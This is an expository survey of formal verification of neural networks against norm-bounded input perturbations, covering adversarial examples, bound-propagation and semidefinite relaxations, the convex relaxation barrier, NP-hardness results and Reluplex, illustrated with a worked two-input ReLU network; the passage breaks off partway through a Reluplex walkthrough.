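# Verifying neural networks against norm-bounded input perturbations: methods, guarantees and limits

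## The question a robustness verifier answers

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on a whole set of inputs, including ones it has never been run on. The most studied property is robustness to small perturbations. Given one input, such as a photograph that the network classifies as a stop sign, a verifier tries to prove that the classification stays the same for every input within a fixed distance of the original. The distance is computed from the pixel values, usually with one of a family of formulas called L^p norms. Interest in such proofs grew out of a 2013 discovery about image classifiers.

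### Why failed attacks prove nothing

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported their discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that a network misclassifies them. They searched for the smallest change r to an image x, measured by Euclidean length, that made the network give x + r a wrong label of their choosing, while keeping every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1. They could only solve this problem approximately, but for every network and every image they tried, they found an altered image that a person could hardly tell from the original. AlexNet classified a set of quite different photographs as "ostrich" after they were altered in this way.

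Random changes to an image do far less harm than deliberate ones. On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, deliberate changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits nearly unreadable to people, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as "pockets" that sampling around an image seldom finds, so testing on noisy copies of an image reveals little about the worst input nearby.

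An attack algorithm searches for the worst input. Most attacks use the gradient to repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, since anyone can feed the altered image to the network and see the wrong label. If the attack fails, there may be no adversarial example, or the search may have missed one, and the result doesn't show which.

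Researchers have often mistaken the failure of an attack for proof of robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at one machine learning conference and found that seven owed their apparent robustness to misleading gradients. Some defences, for instance, put a non-differentiable clean-up step before the classifier, which deprived gradient-based attacks of a usable gradient. Since the step barely changed the image, Athalye and colleagues ran it as usual but computed gradients as if it left the image unchanged. With this and similar techniques, they defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly, at the perturbation sizes the defenders had chosen. By 2025, later analysis had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando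 and colleagues, 2025).

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a defence that gives each class a dummy twin, trains the network to send perturbed images to the twin of their true class, and counts the twin as a correct answer. AutoAttack, the usual set of test attacks, pushed images out of the true class and into its twin, so they still counted as correct. The network classified 58.61% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, but 29.52% under an attack that pushed images away from both labels at once.

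Still, attacks are not weak in general. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) compares the adversarial examples found by a strong attack with the nearest ones, computed exactly, on a network with fewer than 100 hidden units. Measured by the largest change to any pixel, the attack came within about 12% of the true distance on average. In many cases, though, the nearest example was 30 or 40% closer than the one the attack found, because the attack had settled in a local minimum. Someone using only the attack could not have known which cases those were.

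### The network, the ball and the margin

A proof about all nearby inputs requires exact definitions of "network" and "nearby". Verifiers most often handle feed-forward ReLU networks. The input x is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a list of offsets and, except in the last layer, replaces every negative result with zero. That replacement is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The last layer outputs one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The verifier treats the weights and offsets, which are set during training, as constants.

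For a change δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d) to the d input numbers, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, give the standard formula for the size of the change:

‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the formula gives the total size of the changes, and with p = 2 it gives their Euclidean length. As p grows without limit, it approaches the largest single change, which is the L∞ norm. The L^p ball of radius ε around x contains every input whose distance from x is at most ε. For inputs of two numbers, the L1 ball is a diamond, the L2 ball is a disc, and the L∞ ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes.

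Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An L∞ radius of 8/255, the most common choice for small colour photographs, therefore lets every colour value move by up to eight steps, independently of the others. A radius is meaningful only with its norm, because the same change can have different sizes in different norms. An image from CIFAR-10, a widely used set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers; if each moves by the full 8/255, the Euclidean length of the change is about 1.74. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) restricts the ball to values between 0 and 1, since no image file could hold values outside that range.

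Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) recount in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that small balls were originally used to keep the change invisible to people. How well a ball describes the changes a real scene undergoes is a separate and disputed question.

Suppose the network predicts class c at x. For any input x′, let the margin m(x′) be the score of class c minus the highest score of any other class. The network predicts c whenever the margin is positive. It is locally robust at x with radius ε if m(x′) > 0 for every x′ in the ball.

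A regression network outputs a quantity, such as a steering angle, instead of a class, and requiring that quantity to stay exactly constant would be too strict. The usual requirement is that the output f stay within a tolerance η, so that |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ η for every x′ in the ball. Mangal and colleagues note that definitions of robustness for regression vary with what the output is for, whereas everyone uses the same definition for classifiers. The proof techniques for classifiers also work for regression, because the tolerance amounts to two inequalities, one limiting how far the output can rise and the other how far it can fall.

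The definition covers infinitely many inputs, but whether it holds depends only on the minimum of m(x′) over the ball. If the minimum is positive, no input in the ball changes the prediction. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, poses verification as this optimisation problem, with one minimisation for each rival class. Trying out inputs cannot solve it, because an L∞ ball around a CIFAR-10 image has 2^3072 corners and the worst input may not be at a corner.

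### A network small enough to solve by hand

A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows what a verifier has to compute. Its first layer forms x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and applies ReLU to each. Its last layer gives class A a constant score of 2.5 and class B the sum of the two hidden values. The margin of A over B is

m(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At the centre (0, 0) both hidden values are zero, so the network predicts A with a margin of 2.5. The question is whether it still predicts A everywhere in the L∞ ball of radius 1, the square in which x₁ and x₂ each run from −1 to 1.

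The margin is smallest where the two ReLU terms have the largest total, and that total depends on which units are active:

- If x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both negative or zero, the total is 0.
- If only one of them is positive, the total equals that one, which cannot exceed 2 in the square.
- If both are positive, the x₂ terms cancel and the total is 2x₁, which again cannot exceed 2.

The total reaches 2 along the whole right-hand edge of the square, where x₁ = 1. The true minimum margin is therefore 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, and the network is locally robust at (0, 0) with radius 1.

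Working through the same three cases for a square of any radius ε gives a minimum margin of 2.5 − 2ε. The margin is positive for every radius below 1.25 and zero at 1.25, where the classes tie. That limit is the largest safe radius. (The disc and the diamond have the same limit here, because in all three norms the nearest input with zero margin is (1.25, 0).) For networks too large to solve by hand, Tjeng and colleagues point out that a verifier for one fixed radius can also be used to find the largest safe radius by binary search, trying a larger or smaller radius depending on each answer.

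At radius 1.3 the claim is false. The point (1.3, 0) has a margin of −0.1, so the network labels it B. Inputs labelled B fill only about 2% of that square, so even with just two input dimensions, fifty points drawn at random from the square would all miss them more than a third of the time.

If we treat the example as a regression network with output m, the output ranges from 0.5 to 2.5 over the radius-1 square. The network is therefore locally robust on that square only for a tolerance η of at least 2.

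### Proved, refuted or unknown

Few verifiers compute the minimum margin exactly. Many compute a guaranteed lower bound on it, which is often enough. For the example network at radius 1, a lower bound of 0.2 would prove robustness, even though the true minimum is 0.5. A lower bound of −0.3 would leave the question open, because the true minimum could be positive or negative. An input within the radius that has a negative margin disproves robustness.

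A verifier can return "proved", "refuted" (with a counterexample) or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "proved" for a false claim. It is complete, or exact, if it is sound and, given enough time, always returns either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier is sound but may return "unknown", typically because it reasons about a simplified set of outputs that is larger than the real one. This distinction is less sharp in practice, because complete verification is NP-complete and can take impractically long. As Tjeng and colleagues observe, a complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some queries open. Li and colleagues add a class of methods that are sound only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%.

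*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a report on an annual competition for these tools, describes each query as a network, a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. The output condition describes a failure, for instance that some rival class scores highest, so "unsatisfiable" is the desirable answer because it means that no input in the ball causes the failure. A correct proof or a correct counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the organisers run the supposed counterexample through the network. If it does cause the failure, the tool that reported a proof was wrong. The penalty has to be so large because there is no equally simple way to check a proof.

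### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate proves that a network is locally robust at one input for one radius, but not that its prediction there is correct. A network that labels every image "cat" is locally robust at every input and radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and a verifier certifies at a stated radius.

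Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of test inputs that are truly robust, because "unknown" counts as a failure. Accuracy under attack, or empirical robustness, is an upper bound, because an attack may miss an adversarial example. Tjeng and colleagues measured both gaps on an MNIST network trained for robustness at a very large L∞ radius of 0.4. The network classified 73.87% of the test images correctly when they were unaltered and 60.78% under a strong attack. The exact verifier resolved every image and found that 51.02% were robust, while the best earlier incomplete method had certified only 37.51%. The attack therefore overestimated robustness by nearly ten percentage points, and the incomplete method underestimated it by more than thirteen. On a network of the same design trained and tested at a radius of 0.1, the attack was off by only about a quarter of a point and the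 incomplete method by about one and a half, so attack results are least trustworthy when the claimed radius is large.

A draft ISO standard defines robustness much more broadly, as the degree to which a system maintains its performance "under any circumstances". Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) quote this definition in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, and they treat blur, rain, snow and changes of brightness as a separate subject, which researchers mostly assess with benchmark tests rather than proofs.

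A certificate at one input also does not extend to others. Global robustness would mean local robustness at every input. No useful classifier has it, because inputs next to the boundary between two labels are never robust, and any classifier that uses more than one label has such a boundary. The example network is locally robust at (0, 0) with radius 1, but at (1.2, 0), which it also labels A, the margin is only 0.1 and a step of 0.05 to the right reduces it to zero. Certified accuracy on a test set is therefore an estimate for new inputs of the same kind, and does not prove robustness at any particular new input. One remedy that Mangal and colleagues describe is to run the certifier on each input as it arrives and withhold the prediction whenever the check fails. With a required radius of 1, a system built on the example network would return a label at (0, 0) and withhold it at (1.2, 0).

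## Incomplete verification: bounding the output from outside

A system that checks every input as it arrives needs a fast verifier. Incomplete verifiers gain speed by computing only a lower bound on the margin. They find this bound by minimizing the margin over a simpler set that encloses the network's real outputs. The methods differ mainly in the shape of this set. On the example network at radius 1, where the true minimum margin is 0.5, their bounds range from −1.5 to 0.5.

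### Intervals, zonotopes and star sets

Interval propagation is the method that needs the least computation. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, layer by layer. If each input x_j lies between l_j and u_j, the weighted sum Σ w_j x_j + b is smallest when inputs with positive weights are at their lower limits and inputs with negative weights are at their upper limits. The opposite choice gives the largest value. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

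In the example network, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each run from −2 to 2, so both hidden values run from 0 to 2. The margin is 2.5 minus the two hidden values, which gives a lower bound of 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. The bound is so low because intervals give the range of each hidden value separately, without recording which values can occur together. The sum reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and the difference only at (1, −1), so no input makes both hidden values 2.

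Interval propagation's overestimate compounds from layer to layer, even without any ReLU. If one layer computes the sum and difference of two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and the next layer computes the sum and difference of those results, the output is (2x₁, 2x₂). Each entry lies between −2 and 2, but interval propagation returns −4 to 4. After ten such pairs of layers, the intervals are 1,024 times too wide.

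Zonotopes avoid this by representing every value as a formula in shared variables e₁, e₂, …, each between −1 and 1. With x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, the two sums in the example are e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂, which add to exactly 2e₁. Only unstable ReLUs, whose input can be negative or positive, require an approximation. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual one, which encloses the ReLU curve between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). For a range of −2 to 2, the lines are z/2 and z/2 + 1. A new variable represents where the value lies between them, so each hidden value becomes z/2 + 1/2 + e/2 with its own e. The sum of the two hidden values is then at most x₁ + 2, which is at most 3, so the margin is at least −0.5.

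A star set generalises the zonotope by letting its variables satisfy any system of linear inequalities, instead of giving each a separate range from −1 to 1. Weighted sums leave the inequalities unchanged. At an unstable ReLU, the verifier can add a variable for the output and three inequalities that confine it to a triangle around the ReLU curve. Finding the range of a unit then requires solving a linear program, which takes more computation than adding up coefficients. The example again gives −0.5. The verifier can also split the star in two where the ReLU's input is zero, which is exact but can double the number of stars at every unstable unit.

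### Linear bounds propagated backwards

Many of the most scalable verifiers, including CROWN and the closely related DeepPoly, bound the network's output between two linear functions of its input. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN.

They first enclose each ReLU between two lines. If its input z is never positive in the ball, the output is exactly 0, and if z is never negative, the output is exactly z. For an unstable unit with range l to u,

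αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be chosen freely.

The verifier then works backwards from the margin to find a lower bound on it. It replaces each hidden value with its lower line if the value's coefficient is positive, and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. It then writes each z as a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, collects terms, and repeats these steps until only the network's inputs remain. Because the verifier collects terms before taking any minimum, opposite effects can cancel.

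In the example, both hidden values have coefficient −1, so both take the upper line z/2 + 1:

m ≥ 2.5 − (z₁/2 + 1) − (z₂/2 + 1) = 0.5 − (z₁ + z₂)/2 = 0.5 − x₁.

Since x₁ is at most 1, the margin is at least −0.5, the same as with zonotopes.

The verifier obtains the ranges l and u by running the same backward procedure for every unit in every earlier layer, so, as Salman and colleagues point out, the running time grows with the square of the number of layers. Even so, the method is fast enough that Zhang and colleagues bounded a network of more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. CROWN also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh, using tangents and chords as the two lines.

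Early implementations each suited one type of network. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) presented auto_LiRPA, a software library that applies the procedure to any network written as a graph of operations. Each type of operation needs only a rule that turns linear bounds on its output into linear bounds on its inputs. The library goes through the graph in reverse and adds up the coefficients wherever several operations use the same value, much as standard software does when computing gradients. It also offers a forward mode, which expresses each value's bounds in terms of the network's inputs and passes them on towards the output. The operations need not belong to a neural network. For example, *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) applies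 such bounds to a controller together with the equations of motion of the system it controls.

### Where the choice of norm enters

At the end of the backward pass, the verifier has a linear function a·x + b that never exceeds the margin in the ball. Its minimum over an L^p ball of radius ε around x₀ has a closed form:

a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm with exponent q is the dual norm. It is the sum of the absolute coefficients for an L∞ ball, the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector for an L2 ball, and the largest absolute coefficient for an L1 ball. The shape of the ball matters only in this formula, which the verifier uses for every intermediate range and for the final margin.

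In the example, both hidden sums have two coefficients of size 1, so at radius 1 they range over ±2 in the L∞ square, ±√2 in the L2 disc and ±1 in the L1 diamond. The upper lines become z/2 + 1, z/2 + √2/2 and z/2 + 1/2, and the lower bounds on the margin are −0.5, about 0.09 and 0.5. The true minimum is 0.5 in all three sets. The same method therefore fails to prove that the margin is positive for the square, barely proves it for the disc and gives the exact minimum for the diamond.

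The closed form applies only to norm balls, but the final linear function from the backward pass can be minimised over other input sets by other methods. Xu and colleagues use dynamic programming to do this for a text classifier whose input words an attacker may replace with synonyms.

### Choosing the lower slope

The slope α did not appear in the example because both hidden values had negative coefficients. It does affect an upper bound on the margin, which a verifier needs if it treats the example as a regression network. Using the same α for both units gives m ≤ 2.5 − 2αx₁, which is at most 2.5 + 2α. The true maximum is 2.5, so a slope of 0 gives the exact bound, while the zonotope's slope of 1/2 gives 3.5 and a slope of 1 gives 4.5.

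CROWN and DeepPoly choose the slope α that minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU curve. This area is αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2, so they choose α = 1 if u > −l and α = 0 if u < −l. In the example u = −l, so every slope gives the same area, but the bounds still range from 2.5 to 4.5 because the best slope depends on how the rest of the network transforms the unit's output.

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats the slopes as variables and improves them by gradient ascent on the final bound, a method now known as α-CROWN. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time and the result is still sound. The search can also adjust the slopes used to compute the intermediate ranges, which tightens the upper lines too. In the example, the bound on the minimum margin stays at −0.5, because it does not depend on the lower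 slopes and the ranges of the hidden sums are already exact.

### The triangle program and its dual

A verifier can keep both lower bounds, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, for each hidden value a, along with the upper line, instead of choosing a single lower line. These three inequalities form a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU curve between l and u. When the ball is an L∞ ball, the verifier can then minimise the margin by solving a linear program whose constraints are the triangles, the layers' weighted sums and the limits on the input.

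In the example, the triangle program returns −0.5, the same as the methods that need less computation. One of its solutions is at the input (1, 0), where both sums equal 1. The true hidden values there are also 1, but the triangles allow each to be 1.5.

Every linear program has a dual, a maximisation problem whose variables are multipliers on the original constraints. Any admissible multipliers give a valid lower bound, so a verifier can use the dual without solving it to optimality. In 2018 Wong and Kolter proposed setting the multipliers with one backward pass through the network. Salman and colleagues showed that this pass performs the same calculation as backward linear bounds. It reproduces the earlier method Fast-Lin when the lower slope equals the slope of the upper line, and CROWN when the lower slope follows CROWN's rule. With the best possible slopes and the same intermediate ranges,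 the pass reaches the optimum of the triangle program.

### The convex relaxation barrier

These equivalences led Salman and colleagues to ask how good any method of this kind could become. They considered all relaxations that work layer by layer, replacing each activation function with a convex region over the separate ranges of its inputs. They proved that, under mild conditions, the tightest of these relaxations has the same optimum as its dual. They also proved that the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem has this optimum, so using it instead gives no better bound. For ReLU networks, this limit is the bound given by the triangle program when all its intermediate ranges are also computed by triangle programs. α-CROWN can outperform a triangle program that uses looser ranges, but it cannot exceed this limit.

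To find out whether the limit matters in practice, the team computed it for a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They solved linear programs for individual units on a cluster of 1,000 machines, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The results below are for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. They show upper bounds on the share of test images for which some perturbation in the L∞ ball causes a misclassification, alongside the result of an exact verifier with a one-hour time limit.

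| Training | Radius | Exact verifier | Tightest triangle program | Wong and Kolter's backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against attacks | 0.03 | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the networks trained against attacks, the tightest program recovers only part of what the backward pass loses. The exact verifier's time limit cannot explain the remaining gap, since even the upper end of the verifier's range is far below the program's result. The barrier matters much less for the network trained with the bound itself, which is one reason training for verification became its own field.

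The team also compared the largest radius each method could prove with the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded, using ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks trained normally or against attacks, the smallest successful attack radius was 1.5 to 5 times the largest proven radius. Some of that gap may come from weak attacks rather than loose proofs. In the example network, the whole gap comes from the relaxation. The triangle program proves robustness for radii below 0.833, while the true limit is 1.25, which is 1.5 times as large.

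### Relaxations that escape the barrier

The barrier applies only to methods that relax each activation over separate ranges of its inputs, so a verifier can avoid it by using more information about which values can occur together.

One way is to relax each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) derives the tightest convex region for the pair when the previous layer's values lie in a box. In the example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) never exceeds 1 + x₂ in the square, because x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ is at least −1. Similarly, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) never exceeds 1 − x₂. Adding the two inequalities cancels x₂ and limits the total to 2, which gives the exact margin of 0.5. A unit with many inputs can need exponentially many such inequalities, but the paper's algorithm can find a violated one in linear time and add only those it needs.

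Multi-neuron relaxations add inequalities that involve several units at once. In the example, adding a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2 is enough for the linear program to also return exactly 0.5. This inequality holds because each hidden value is at most the absolute value of its sum, and |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| equals twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|.

PRIMA (Müller et al., 2022) finds such inequalities automatically for small, overlapping groups of units. It encloses the joint inputs of a group in a polyhedron and splits the polyhedron by which units are active. Each ReLU is linear within each piece, so PRIMA can compute the outputs piece by piece and then enclose them all in one convex set. The number of pieces can double with every unit in the group, and a large network has very many possible groups.

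*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) reduces this computation by deriving joint inequalities for only a few units. It selects them with heuristics that complete verifiers already use to decide which unit to split into cases, since both tasks need units whose relaxation is especially loose. Added to the verifier Marabou, the method solved 49% more robustness queries on fully connected MNIST networks than Marabou alone, and took 17% less time. The comparison covers only bounding methods within Marabou, so it doesn't show how Marabou with this method compares with other verifiers.

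Semidefinite relaxations start from the fact that a hidden value a equals ReLU(z) exactly when a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0. The method replaces every product of two unknowns with a new unknown and arranges these in a matrix. If the entries were actual products, the matrix would have rank one. The relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite (have no negative eigenvalues), which makes the problem convex.

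In the example, the two product equations add up to (s² + d²)/2 = x₁s + x₂d, where s = a₁ + a₂ and d = a₁ − a₂. For inputs in the square, the right-hand side is at most s + |d|, so (s − 1)² + (|d| − 1)² ≤ 2 and s cannot exceed 1 + √2. The semidefinite relaxation attains this maximum, so its lower bound on the margin is about 0.09. The bound isn't exact, but it is positive, which proves robustness at radius 1.

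All the bounds for the example change in proportion to the radius, so each method has a largest radius up to which it can prove the network robust in the L∞ norm:

| Method | Bound on the margin at radius 1 | Largest provable radius |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.5 | 0.625 |
| Zonotopes, linear bounds, triangle program | −0.5 | 0.833 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 0.09 | 1.04 |
| ReLU relaxed with its weighted sum | 0.5 | 1.25 |
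| Joint constraint on both units | 0.5 | 1.25 |

In general, Li and colleagues rank multi-neuron relaxations as the tightest, followed by semidefinite relaxations and the triangle program. However, Salman and colleagues note that the triangle program is sometimes tighter than the semidefinite relaxation, for instance when a layer has only one unit. Tighter methods also need more computation. According to Li and colleagues, for l layers of w units, the computation grows as lw² for interval propagation and as lw³ for backward linear bounds, while multi-neuron methods can require exponential time, depending on how many constraints they use. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes full semidefinite verification as prohibitive beyond about 10,000 units, whereas bound propagation can handle millions.

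Much of the recent progress concerns the L2 norm, where using a separate range for each value gives especially loose bounds. The corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times as far for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. SDP-CROWN (2025) reduces this looseness by using a semidefinite relaxation to derive linear bounds that hold over a ball or an ellipsoid. It then propagates these bounds backwards, as CROWN does.

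In the example network, the L2 disc of radius 1 maps to a disc of radius √2 of pairs (z₁, z₂). Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the hidden values sum to x₁ + (|z₁| + |z₂|)/2. On the disc of pairs, |z₁| + |z₂| is at most 2, so the sum is at most x₁ + 1 and the margin is at least 0.5, whereas the separate ranges gave a lower bound of only 0.09.

In most networks, however, a layer's weights turn a ball into a tilted ellipsoid. SDP-CROWN encloses this in another ellipsoid, which can be much larger, with axes that line up with the coordinates. This works well only if training has limited how strongly each layer can stretch its input. Chiu and colleagues instead keep the tilted shape as an additional constraint. Enforcing it exactly would require a large semidefinite program at every step, so they replace it with a stricter condition on sums of matrix entries that graphics processors can evaluate quickly.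 They also let the slopes of the upper and lower bounds vary freely.

On a CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks, with an L2 radius of 32/255, α-CROWN certified 0.5% of the test images and SDP-CROWN 9%, while the new method certified 39.5% at about 25 seconds per image. Adding case splitting raised the new method's result to 49%. An attack left 63.5% of the test images correctly classified, so up to 14.5% of the test images may be robust but not certified. On networks whose training had limited the stretching, the new method improved on SDP-CROWN by only 2 to 11.5 percentage points.

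### Why bounds loosen, and what attention adds

A larger radius loosens linear bounds by making more units unstable and widening the ranges of those that were already unstable. At z = 0 the upper line exceeds the ReLU curve by −ul/(u − l), which doubles when l and u both double. For example, around the point (0.5, 0), both units of the example network stay active up to radius 0.25, so backward linear bounds are exact up to that radius and begin to lose accuracy beyond it. Chiu and colleagues observed the same pattern on larger networks. The methods gave similar bounds at small radii, but as the radius grew, the bounds from α-CROWN and SDP-CROWN deteriorated much faster than those from the new method.

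Depth loosens the bounds further because the ranges in each layer depend on the relaxations in earlier layers. A range that is too wide makes a stable unit appear unstable or moves an upper line further from the curve, which widens the ranges in the next layer. Salman and colleagues list this accumulation as one of three causes of looseness, along with the use of separate ranges and the error at each unstable unit, and warn that it can be severe in very deep or recurrent networks.

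Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. Their attention layers compute scores by multiplying pairs of values that both depend on the input, convert the scores into weights with the softmax function, and multiply these weights by further input-dependent values. A verifier can enclose a product xy between planes. For example, one lower plane follows from the fact that (x − l_x)(y − l_y) is never negative when l_x and l_y are the lower limits of x and y. The error of such a plane can be as large as the width of x's range times the width of y's range. Doubling both ranges can quadruple this error, whereas doubling a ReLU's input range only doubles the error of its upper line.

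Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all scores, so the weights always add up to 1. Bounding each step separately loses that relationship. If two scores each range from −1 to 1, interval propagation through the exponentials, the sum and the division gives an upper bound of about 3.7 for each weight, although no weight can exceed 1. Rewriting the first weight as 1/(1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)), where s₁ and s₂ are the scores, gives the correct range of 0.12 to 0.88. But separate ranges for the two weights still allow totals from 0.24 to 1.76, and the next layer's bounds have to cover all of them.

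## Exact verification: proof or counterexample

All the looseness in the bounds on the example network came from its two unstable ReLUs. An exact verifier removes this looseness by treating each unstable ReLU's active state, where the output equals the input, separately from its inactive state, where the output is zero. Once every unstable ReLU has a fixed state, the network is a linear function of its input, and a linear program can find the exact minimum margin among the inputs that produce this pattern of states. But k unstable ReLUs can have 2^k patterns. The example network has at most four, but a network with a few hundred unstable ReLUs can have more than any computer could check, so exact verifiers need ways to rule out most patterns without examining each one.

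### Why no known method is fast on every network

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that verification is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. For verification, the proposed solution is a counterexample. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

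The argument translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a ReLU network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each demanding that at least one of three conditions hold, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₅ is true". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. In the network, each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and 1 − x represents the opposite of x. A clause with conditions q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

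y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one condition holds and 0 if none does. The output adds up the clauses, so with n clauses it reaches n only if the formula has a solution. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether the output can reach n would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

However, this translation fails because a real network's inputs can lie between 0 and 1. For example, the formula (x ∨ x ∨ x) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬x) has no solution, but both clauses come out as 1 when x = ½. Katz and colleagues added a small ReLU circuit to each input to exclude such values. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that this circuit accepts every value between 0 and 1. They replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

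Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the argument that the problem belongs to NP. A counterexample is quick to check only if its numbers are short enough, and Katz and colleagues had not shown that they are. Sälzer and Lange proposed checking the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs instead, because a linear program can determine in polynomial time whether any input that produces a given pattern is a counterexample. Verification therefore takes polynomial time for networks whose number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs they have.

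The problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. In Sälzer and Lange's construction for this case, every input ranges from 0 to 1, so the input set is an L∞ ball of radius ½ centred on the point with all coordinates ½. With n variables, the output never exceeds n/2 in this ball and reaches n/2 only if the formula has a solution. Checking whether the margin, defined as n/2 minus the output, falls to zero somewhere in the ball is a local robustness problem, so local robustness itself is hard to decide. Some of these constructions used hidden units without an activation function, but an extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves hardness for networks with ReLU units only.

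Even an approximate answer can be hard to compute. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the L1 distance to the nearest adversarial example within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of units in the network.

These theorems concern the hardest networks of a given size, and trained networks can be much easier. Tjeng and colleagues counted how many ReLUs were unstable in balls of radius 0.1 around MNIST images:

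| Training | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Wong and Kolter's bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| With Wong and Kolter's bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Against attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| With a semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The smallest network took the longest to verify, and the verifier left about 16% of its images unresolved after 20 minutes each. The two networks with 4,804 ReLUs have the same design, but one took nearly forty times as long as the other. The slower one had more unstable units, and quick bounds ruled out only about three of the nine rival classes on average, compared with between six and seven for the faster one.

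### Reluplex: repairing an inconsistent solution

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs. To look for a counterexample, it gives each ReLU an input variable z and an output variable a, then searches for values that meet all the conditions. The simplex method keeps the network's linear equations true while it moves out-of-range variables back into their permitted ranges. Reluplex also lets a differ from ReLU(z) temporarily and repairs these mismatches one at a time.

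On the example network with radius 1.3, a search for an input with a margin of at most 0 could run as follows:

1. With every input and hidden value at 0, the margin is 2.5, which is too high. Reluplex raises a₁ to 2.5, which lowers the margin to 0.
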